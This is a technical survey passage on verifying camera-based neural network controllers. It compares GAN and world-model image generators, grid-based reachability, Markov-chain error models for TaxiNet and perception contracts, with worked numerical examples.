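They first trained a convolutional GAN, then trained a plain network with four layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its images, because most verifiers at the time required plain ReLU networks. They also tried training the plain network directly against the discriminator, but it learned to generate only images of the gaps between the runway dashes, so a proof using it would have covered only a runway with no dashes.

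They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all z. These bounds determine which cells the aircraft can reach next. Working backwards from the runway's edges, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for cells where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn.

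They also computed the reachable set forwards from all positions on the runway, with headings within 10 degrees of straight. After 16 seconds the set stopped changing, which makes it an invariant set close to the centreline, so this part of the proof holds for unlimited time. The taxiing network that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed in continuous time is a joined network of this kind.

### How a grid loses precision

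Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found two reasons this method's bounds are loose. First, the method computes a range of steering angles for a whole cell, then computes the motion as if every angle in that range could occur in every state of the cell. This is the same mistake that led to the ±1.52 bound for the example car. Second, the method rounds the reachable set up to whole grid cells after every step.

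Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by analysing the generator, controller and plant together. Adding the plant as a last layer for α,β-CROWN failed on the taxiing problem because the initial rough bounds on the steering angle were too wide to give a finite bound on its tangent, which appears in the equations of motion. They instead used the exact verifier nnenum, which tracks how each output depends on the input, and enclosed the plant in a linear formula plus an error term. To reduce the second error, they unrolled two steps into one large network, so that rounding happens half as often.

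From a single starting cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. The joint analysis found 40, and unrolling reduced this to 25. Starting from the whole runway, the reachable sets stopped changing at 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively, so the original method's final set was 175% larger than the smallest one. The two-step analysis took about 3,950 hours of computing, compared with 51 for one step.

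They also introduced an emergency-braking benchmark with larger images, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle and must stop before reaching it. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle (up to 60 metres) and the car's speed (up to 30 metres per second). A convolutional network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 grey image, and a second network uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times per second. The image generator is a GAN that takes the distance and four latent variables as inputs. The grid has 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

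Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, not even the one where the car is about 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. In the model, a car at that speed stops within 2 centimetres even if it doesn't brake. But it may cross into the next cell before it stops, and the analysis then treats it as if it could be anywhere in that cell, again moving at 0.3 metres per second. Because this rounding repeats at each step, the analysis can't rule out that a nearly stationary car reaches the obstacle.

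Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions in 3,463 others, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, undecided. The network became too large to analyse in practice beyond three steps.

Lowering the control rate helped more. Only 7.4% of the cells stayed undecided at 10 decisions per second and 3.5% at five, although the number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7% and 4.4%, respectively. The car brakes slightly worse at these rates, but it moves farther in each step, so rounding matters less. Most of the undecided cells at the original rate were therefore due to the limits of the method rather than the car.

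### Deciding every cell

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, finished the grayscale benchmark with the same GAN. They first simulated 5,000 runs per cell and counted the whole cell as unsafe if any run ended in a confirmed collision. For the other cells, they computed bounds on distance and speed from one step to the next, without rounding them to the grid. A cell is safe if the upper bound on speed reaches 0 while the lower bound on distance is still positive.

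If the bounds are too loose, the procedure tunes them and splits the cell into smaller pieces. It then tries unrolling several steps, and finally combines the forward bounds with a backward analysis, as FABRIC does.

The procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found 3,464 unsafe, leaving none undecided. Forward bounds alone proved 2,208 cells safe, tuning and splitting added 551, and backward analysis added 3,774. Unrolling, which Cai and colleagues had relied on, added only three, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet worked out why. The run took 1,043 hours on H100 GPUs, about 1,030 of them for cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

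The large number of unsafe cells is weak evidence about the network, because no controller could avoid a collision in 31.5% of the state space. Full braking decelerates the modelled car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, and in those states the obstacle is closer than that.

### The case for one image per state

The latent variables in both GANs have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range they should have. Katz and colleagues trained theirs on values from −1 to 1, noticed artefacts in images near the ends of that range, and verified only values from −0.8 to 0.8. The braking benchmark uses −0.01 to 0.01. Neither range corresponds to a known range of weather or light. A wider range makes the set of possible images larger, which loosens every later bound.

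Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, therefore removed z. They argue that GANs use latent variables to produce varied pictures, while a verifier needs the exact picture that belongs to a state. Their generator is a world model, a network that learns to produce an environment's observations, and it draws one 96 × 96 grey image per state. Training on pairs of a state s and its real image o minimises

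(picture error) + λ·(π(g(s)) − π(o))².

The image error gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for control. The second term penalises the generator when the controller acts differently on the generated image than on the real one.

In a November 2026 revision, Geng and colleagues compared their model, which has no latent variables, with a GAN on four tasks, using the same verifier and starting sets. They computed a range for the margin by which runs meet or miss the requirement. They call this margin robustness, but it is different from local robustness. Their model's ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the GAN's, and its reachable sets over the whole run were 2 to 637 times smaller. Its images were also more accurate, with a mean squared pixel error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower.

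They found that, on average, the generator and controller caused between 67% and 78% of the remaining looseness, depending on the task, and the plant caused the rest. The generator and controller's share was smallest for small starting sets, where the picture hardly changes, and reached 83% to 96% for the largest ones. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces therefore helps more than a better analysis of the motion. They choose which state variable to split by its effect on the controller's current and later actions. With four-dimensional starting sets and a limit of 800 seconds, this left 8% of the starting states undecided for a cart that balances a pole and 56% for a braking car.

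Three of the four tasks are standard exercises from the Gym collection (balancing a pole on a cart, driving out of a valley and controlling a pendulum), in which the simulator draws exactly one picture for each state. In these tasks, a GAN's latent variables represent variation that doesn't exist, so removing them is clearly right. The comparison is less informative for an outdoor camera, because a generator can also produce narrow bounds by leaving out images that occur in practice. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting or cluttered backgrounds.

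### The case for physical latent variables

The example car shows how a generator that leaves out variation can make an unsafe car look safe. Suppose the car's perception network is accurate at noon but overestimates x by 0.8 at dusk, and half the training pictures come from each time of day. A generator that draws one picture per state and is trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the noon and dusk pictures. If the network responds linearly to brightness, its error on the average picture is 0.4. This is within the tolerance of 0.714, so a verifier proves that the loop with the generator is safe. But at dusk, the real car starts in the middle of its lane and leaves it on the fourth step.

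Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, z is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. Verification over all z in that range therefore has a clear physical meaning, and it would detect the failure at dusk.

Their generator turns the state into a stack of coarse feature maps and enlarges them step by step into a picture. The latent variables enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift each map h:

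(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z),

with γ and β linear in z up to a constant. The state thus determines where things are in the picture, and the sun changes mainly how bright they look. The product of γ and h is the only unusual operation for a verifier, and a standard trick encloses it between linear bounds. If γ is at least a and h is at least c, then (γ − a)(h − c) can't be negative, which rearranges to

γh ≥ ah + cγ − ac.

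Similar inequalities give the other bounds.

They collected 13,056 frames from 240 drives in the simulator CARLA and trained the model on 150 of those drives. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai and colleagues had used for colour images, and training takes about 30 seconds. The verification problem with the colour GAN didn't even fit into the memory of an H100. With the new generator, the procedure had decided more than 80% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours:

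| Generator | Decisions per second | Analysis by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | 20 | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | 20 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour GAN | 10 | Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
| Colour world model | 20 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The procedure had not yet started on 1,822 of the last 1,825 cells. On the grey benchmark, the final fifth of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if it follows the same pattern.

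The proof is more conservative about the sun's position than necessary. The sun stays at one altitude in each training drive, but the verifier lets z take a new value at every step, so the proof also covers cases where the sun moves from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. This loosens the bounds but doesn't invalidate the result.

The conditions the model omits are a greater concern. Its training images come from a single simulated town, and at a given state only the sun's altitude can vary. Rain, fog and a dirty lens would each require another latent variable and training images labeled with its value. A GAN doesn't need such labels and can learn variation nobody thought to name, as with the dashes on the runway, but then no one knows how much of that variation the chosen range of latent values covers.

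Dropping the latent variable z makes sense if the state determines the image, as in a simulator with fixed lighting. For an outdoor camera, physical latent variables are the better choice, and the proof should come with a list of the conditions they cover.

Another approach organises the pictures by action instead of state. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a variational autoencoder to compress driving images into eight numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. They label points in this eight-dimensional space with the action the controller should take. The labels help specify correct behaviour for a single pass through the network, but a closed-loop proof also requires knowing which pictures belong to which state.

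### The cost of attention layers

Many modern vision networks use attention layers, which compute weights from the image that set how strongly each part of it influences the others. The layer then multiplies these weights by other quantities that also depend on the image. Bound propagation is exact when a layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, as a convolutional layer does, but gives looser bounds when both factors are uncertain.

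Cai and colleagues' three-step analysis of their braking system took 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional version and 3,609 for the version with attention. The second version is also larger and uses colour images, so attention explains only part of the difference.

Akinwande and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They paired their colour generator with three perception networks and counted how many cells they could prove safe in 10 GPU-hours:

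| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 |

Attention more than halved the number of proofs at nearly the same network size and accuracy. The large network estimates distances more than twice as accurately as the others, but each of its proofs takes about an hour. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used the convolutional network for their main colour result, so the finding of 4,677 safe cells doesn't apply to the attention network in the original benchmark. An engineer currently has to choose between a more accurate network and one that is practical to verify over the whole state space.

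The annual competition for network verifiers includes related problems. Ladner and colleagues describe a set in which a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifiers have to prove that the two distances match. The networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, which consist largely of attention layers, and the images are up to 64 × 64 pixels. These are single-pass problems, but faster methods for them would also speed up closed-loop proofs.

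### What the proof covers

A cell that passes has the following property. For every starting state s₀ in the cell and every sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … of values in Z, the run

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(g(s_t, z_t)))

avoids the bad states. The real camera h doesn't appear in this statement. To transfer the result to the real loop, one would have to show that in every state the loop can reach, each image the camera can take is among those that g can draw with z in Z. None of these projects proves this. Cai and colleagues state plainly that safety with the GAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, and present their method as an addition to simulation and testing.

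The generator can draw images that no camera would take without making the verification unsound, though the verifier may then raise a false alarm. If the generator misses images that the camera does take, the verifier may approve an unsafe system. A generator should therefore produce too much variety rather than too little.

Researchers instead measure how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. Akinwande and colleagues used two common measures on images not used to train their models. Root-mean-square pixel error is 0 for a perfect copy, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and is 1 for a perfect copy.

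| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN (plain network) | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

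The world models are better throughout, although the test somewhat favours the colour one because it received the true altitude of the sun for each image, whereas the GANs generated a single image with their latent variables at the centre of the range. The table also shows that all 10,000 verdicts in the complete result for the grey benchmark concern the generator with the lowest structural similarity of the six.

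Neither measure limits the worst case, because both are averages over pixels and images. If ten pixels of a 32 × 32 grey image are completely wrong and the rest are perfect, the pixel error is √(10/1024), or about 0.10. That is lower than any value in the table for the braking benchmark, but those ten pixels could make up an entire distant obstacle.

Katz and colleagues measured coverage in the direction the condition requires, from real images to generated ones. For each training image, they used a network verifier to find the closest image their generator can produce in the same state. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so turning one white pixel black gives a distance of 1. The share of training images within a chosen distance shows how much of the real variety the generator covers. This measure identified the generator that had failed to learn the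 dashes. The verifier searches all permitted z for each image, which is a stronger check than comparing the image with one sample. But the measure covers only the collected images, and a small distance doesn't ensure that the controller reacts the same way to both images.

Action error measures how much the controller's output differs between the real and the generated picture. Geng and colleagues found it 1.6 to 16.9 times lower for their model than for the GAN. Their training objective includes this error, which partly answers an objection from Santa Cruz and colleagues that work with GAN cameras builds the perception model without regard to what the controller needs. However, a generator tuned to one controller may have to be retrained for the next. Akinwande and colleagues train their generator on the images alone.

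A guaranteed limit on the action error would be enough to transfer a proof. The example car stays in its lane if its action is always within 0.5 of −0.7x. But the published action errors come from sampled images. To extend them to the states between those samples, engineers would again need to know how fast the error can change with the state.

A further gap separates simulators from real cameras, since the taxiing images come from X-Plane and the frames for the colour world model from CARLA. Akinwande and colleagues want to train on real camera data next. The Gaussian splats of *Abstract Rendering* can already be learned from photographs, and they too are image generators, with the camera's pose as the state. If blob i has colour c_i, depth d_i and opacity a_i at a given pixel, the pixel's colour is the sum over all blobs of

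c_i · a_i · (the product of 1 − a_j over all blobs j in front of i).

The usual program first sorts the blobs by depth. When the camera's position is uncertain, several blobs could be in front, and allowing for every order can raise the pixel's upper bound to white. Li and colleagues compare depths pair by pair instead of sorting, as in the formula, and bound each blob's contribution separately. This tightens the bounds, but a splat scene still shows a place only as it looked when someone photographed it.

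An "unsafe" verdict is easier to check than a proof because it comes with a starting state and a sequence of latent values that lead to a collision. Engineers can recreate that starting state in the simulator or on a test track. If z is the altitude of the sun, they can also choose a matching time of day for the test.

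## Replacing camera and network with measured error rates

When a separate controller does the steering, the camera affects the steering only through the estimates that the network makes from its images. Engineers can therefore replace the camera and the network in the closed-loop model with measured error rates. To get these rates, they run the network on images whose true state they know and count how often it mistakes one state for another. The size of the resulting model depends on how many different estimates the network can give, not on the number of pixels or neurons.

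### From test images to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in their 2023 case study of TaxiNet, the Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted its heading estimates (the share of each row is in brackets):

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) |
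| Straight | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) |
| Right | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. The aircraft was heading straight in 4,748 + 2,139 + 148 = 7,035 images, and the network classified 4,748 of them correctly, a fraction of 0.675. It recognises left headings far better than right ones, possibly because of where the camera is mounted on the aircraft.

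A similar table covers the distance from the centre line in five positions: centre (within 1.6 metres), left and right (up to 4.8 metres), and far left and far right (up to 8 metres).

With the two tables, the loop becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and an estimated heading from the rows for the true state. It then looks up the controller's command for that estimate and moves the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues draw the two estimates independently, which is a simplification. The model checker PRISM computes the probability of an error over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

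### Two wrong turns

The first two decisions are easy to work out by hand. An aircraft that starts in the centre, heading straight, takes at least two decisions to break the 35-degree heading limit, because it breaks the limit only if it turns further in the direction it is already heading.

The controller turns right if the network estimates "centre, heading left", or if it places the aircraft left of the centre and heading left or straight. An aircraft in the centre appears to be in the centre with probability 0.842 and to the left with probability 0.010. The probability of a right turn is therefore

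0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.304 + 0.675) = 0.266.

The aircraft is now right of the centre and heading right. In this position, the network places it in the centre with probability 0.339 and to the left with probability 0.001. A second right turn has the probability

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.107 + 0.377) = 0.037.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0098. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing to this, because the network never misclassified a left heading as a right one. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance of breaking the heading limit within two decisions.

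That is far too high for an aircraft, but the calculation also shows which error to reduce. Nearly all of the 1% comes from images in which the network wrongly estimates a left heading. If engineers halved the rate at which it mistakes right for left, currently 0.107, the 1% would halve too.

### A guard, and the uncertainty in the counts

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It uses rules that set conditions on the values of neurons in the network's last layers. Of the 5,554 images used to find the rules, 755 met all eight conditions of one rule, and the network's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees for all of them. If an image matches a selected rule, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

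Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the guard. On those images, heading accuracy was 76% and position accuracy was 66%, compared with 70% and 62% on the full set. Repeating the calculation above with the new tables gives a probability of 0.43% instead of 0.98%. A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the risk because the guard removes many of the most harmful mistakes. For example, the network now mistakes a right heading for a left one in only 4.8% of cases.

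The rates are estimates. With 211 mistakes in 1,972 images, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of 0.107 is about 0.093 to 0.121. Over that range, the unguarded result varies from 0.85% to 1.1%, even if every other rate is exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty in all the rates with a tool called FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the final probability. FACT did not get past four time steps within two hours.

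Even for four steps, the analysis had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. But zero mistakes in 2,101 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Including these transitions made very little difference in the one case that could be computed both ways.

### Bright and dark taxiways

A single table averages over all the conditions in the data. Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, the network classified more of the dark images as heading left (621) than as heading straight (499).

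They therefore built a separate Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each starting cell s, they compute two things:

- b(s), the probability of an error during the scenario
- A(s, s′), the probability of finishing the scenario in cell s′ without an error

If one scenario follows another, the aircraft can fail during the first, or survive it and fail during the second. The combined error probability is therefore b₁ + A₁b₂, where A₁b₂ weights the second scenario's error probabilities by how likely the aircraft is to start that scenario from each position. Engineers can join these summaries in any sequence by multiplying matrices.

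The results below assume the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, with probability at least 0.9. The remaining probability goes to the worst possible starting cells.

| Lighting over 40 steps | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the system's danger in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark. An engineer with the separate results could restrict the system to daylight.

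Engineers often don't know the order of conditions in advance, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for combining bounds. Suppose the first scenario fails with probability at most ε, and an aircraft that survives it meets the starting conditions under which the second fails with probability at most ε′. Then both together fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

If an aircraft that survives a scenario always meets the original starting conditions again, the bound for k scenarios is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives 9.6% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. For bright and dark conditions in any order, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios.

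They applied the same method to a simulated racing car whose network estimates the car's state from 21 LiDAR distances. A scenario is a piece of track, and an error is a collision or a failure to finish the piece within 30 steps. From a good start, the error probability was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns, so the car is much safer driving clockwise. On straight track, it was 0 for any number of pieces. For right turns and straights in any order, the bound on the error probability is 13% per piece. Adding left turns raises the bound to 74%, which is nearly useless.

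These figures apply to a car that always has correct information about which kind of track it is on. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the models are so coarse. The comparisons between conditions are more informative.

### Sets of acceptable estimates

Measured errors can also support a worst-case proof, which must hold for every estimate in a set, however rare. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method. It divides the states into cells and constructs a set of estimates for each cell. Regression on a training set of true values and the network's estimates gives the centre of the set, which accounts for any systematic bias in the network. An optimiser then finds the distance from the centre to the nearest unsafe estimate, and the radius is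 just below that distance.

For the example car with u = −0.7ŝ, suppose the network overestimates x by 0.3 on average, so the set for position x is centred on x + 0.3. The nearest unsafe estimate is 1.01 from this centre in the right half of the lane, but only 0.41 from it in the left half, because overestimating x there steers the car towards the edge. With a single cell for the whole lane, the radius would be 0.41 everywhere.

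Hsieh and colleagues use CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to confirm that the loop is safe if every estimate lies in its set. They can't prove that estimates from the real camera and network always do, so they measure precision, the share of test estimates that lie in their sets.

The main test used LaneNet, a network that detects lanes in 512 by 256 pixel images, on a simulated electric vehicle. In parts of the state space, precision was above 90% with a probability of at least 0.9. Precision was poor when the vehicle was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, which should be the safest state.

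This is because they chose to prove that the tracking error never grows from one step to the next. If the example car had to meet this requirement, its perception error could be at most 0.714|x|, which is 0.007 when the car is 0.01 from the middle. If the car only had to stay in the lane, the error could be as large as 1.43 in the middle. A poor precision score can therefore result from an unnecessarily strict invariant rather than a bad network.

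*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, found that precision rose with smaller cells and with testing on one type of road instead of three. It warns against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how the test distribution relates to the one on the road. Precision is also pessimistic, because some estimates outside the circular set are harmless.

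### Contracts learned from images

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the circles with logical formulas. A perception contract is a formula that defines which pairs of true state and estimate are allowed. It has to allow every pair from the training images, and the loop has to preserve its invariant for every pair the formula allows.

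Their algorithm alternates between a learner, which proposes a contract in the form of a decision tree, and a verifier, which looks for an allowed pair that breaks the invariant. For the example car, the learner might propose that ŝ may be anything between −1 and 1. The verifier would answer with x = 1 and ŝ = 0, which moves the car to 1.2. The learner would then split the lane, and could arrive at this contract:

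- if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, ŝ is between −0.57 and 0.57
- if x is above 0.5, ŝ is between 0.29 and 2.28
- if x is below −0.5, ŝ is between −2.28 and −0.29

Unlike the weakest assumption, this contract fits the mistakes the network actually makes. No contract can include a network mistake that breaks the invariant.

Checking test drives for contract violations reveals more than checking them for crashes. A bad estimate that would make a car run off a wet road may cause no crash on a dry one. The estimate violates the contract whether or not the car crashes, so engineers can learn of the danger from the dry drive. But as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge, testing can't prove that the network will always satisfy its contract.

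A controller in operation has only the estimate, so Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn an inverse contract that takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend contracts to cover whether a system converges on a target, not just whether it stays in a safe set, and use them to find the range of lighting and other conditions in which an automated landing system remains stable.

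### Controllers that turn images directly into actions

An action network gives no state estimate to compare with the true state. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, therefore train small networks, which take the state as input, to imitate the large one, which takes images. Existing tools can compute reachable sets for the small networks. Geng and colleagues then widen those sets to allow for the difference between the small networks and the large one.

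To measure the difference, they start both controllers from the same state and record the largest distance between the two trajectories at any time. They do this for k random starting states and sort the k distances. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, takes the r-th smallest distance as the bound, where

r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

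If a new run comes from the same distribution, its distance is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so it is within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α. Geng and colleagues used 60 runs per region and α = 0.05, so the bound is the 58th smallest distance, and the probability is at least 58/61, or 95.1%. With fewer than 19 runs, the method gives no finite bound at this level.

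They also tried bounding the difference between the two controllers' actions, and compared both versions with conformal prediction alone, without reachable sets. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified, with simulations as the standard of truth:

| Task | Conformal prediction alone | Bound on trajectories | Bound on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
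| Car in a valley | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Bounding the trajectories worked best. Bounding the actions is more conservative because the reachability tool has to assume the worst action error at every step. In all cases, at least 97.9% of the cells that a method declared safe were safe in simulation.

The ranking argument shows only that the widened sets contain the trajectory from one randomly chosen start with at least 95% probability. This is weaker than the published theorem, which states that they contain the whole reachable set with 95% probability. If 3% of starting states led to very different trajectories, the 58th of 60 distances would usually be too small to cover them. The widened sets would then miss part of the reachable set, although they would still contain a random trajectory at least 95% of the time.

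*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) returns to approximate sensor models, which failed for pixels, and gives them measured error bounds. It uses a pretrained vision network to reduce images of at least 512 by 512 pixels to a short list of numbers. A linear formula predicts this list from the state, with an error bound that depends on the state. The method then optimises a controller that keeps the system within its limits for every error up to the bound. The controller can also steer towards places where the camera is more informative. The method worked for a simulated car, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and a real ground robot. Because the bounds come from calibration data, the guarantee holds only as far as those data are representative.

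### Errors that persist

The Markov chain draws a new, independent error at each step, whereas real errors often have causes that last, such as a low sun. Suppose the example car's network overestimates x by 0.8 in 10% of images and is exact in the rest. A car that starts in the middle leaves its lane within four steps only if all four estimates are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they come from glare that lasts for the whole drive, it is one in ten, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

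The 1% result for TaxiNet has the same weakness. It comes from multiplying the rate of mistaking straight for left (0.304) by the rate of mistaking right for left (0.107). If the same glare causes both mistakes, the second becomes much more likely after the first, and the result could rise to about 3%. The guard's abort rule also depends on images being rejected independently. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts. But a shadow across the taxiway could cause ten in a row every time the aircraft passes it.

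Separate tables for bright and dark light remove part of this problem, because the lighting then stays the same for a whole scenario. Errors within each scenario are still assumed to be independent. The trajectory bound in *Bridging Dimensions* avoids this assumption by treating a whole run as one sample, so only the runs have to be independent.

Contracts also cover errors that persist from one image to the next, since the loop is safe for any sequence of estimates within the contract. But the estimate from every image in a run has to meet the contract. If each one violates it with probability at most p, a run of 200 images contains a violation with probability at most 200p, however the errors depend on one another. To keep this bound to 1%, p must be at most 1 in 20,000, so precision of around 90% is far too low. Showing with 95% confidence that p is this small takes about 60,000 independent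 test images with no violations.

### Images unlike the test data

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images and a test set drawn independently from it. They call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important. Snow, a new airport or a scratched lens would each change the error rates, so the computed probability would no longer apply to the system.

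The closed loop can shift the distribution of camera images even if the surroundings stay the same. For example, one cell of the TaxiNet model covers every position from 1.6 to 4.8 metres right of the centre line. If most test images come from the inner part of this range but the controller tends to leave the aircraft in the outer part, the measured error rates for the cell are wrong. Watson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the cell and the lighting together determine the error rates.

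*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from the model, and then uses data from the environment where the system will operate to check whether the guarantee holds there. *ScenicProver* (2025) lets engineers combine proofs for some components with test results for others, but leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

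Measured error rates describe images that arrive by chance, so they do not hold when an attacker can manipulate the images. TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one in 10.7% of the test images, but someone who can paint marks on the taxiway or shine a light into the camera may be able to cause that mistake at will. Two estimates of "centre, heading left" in a row are enough to take an aircraft from the centre line past its heading limit. The Markov chain gives this a probability of about 1%, but under such an attack it is certain.
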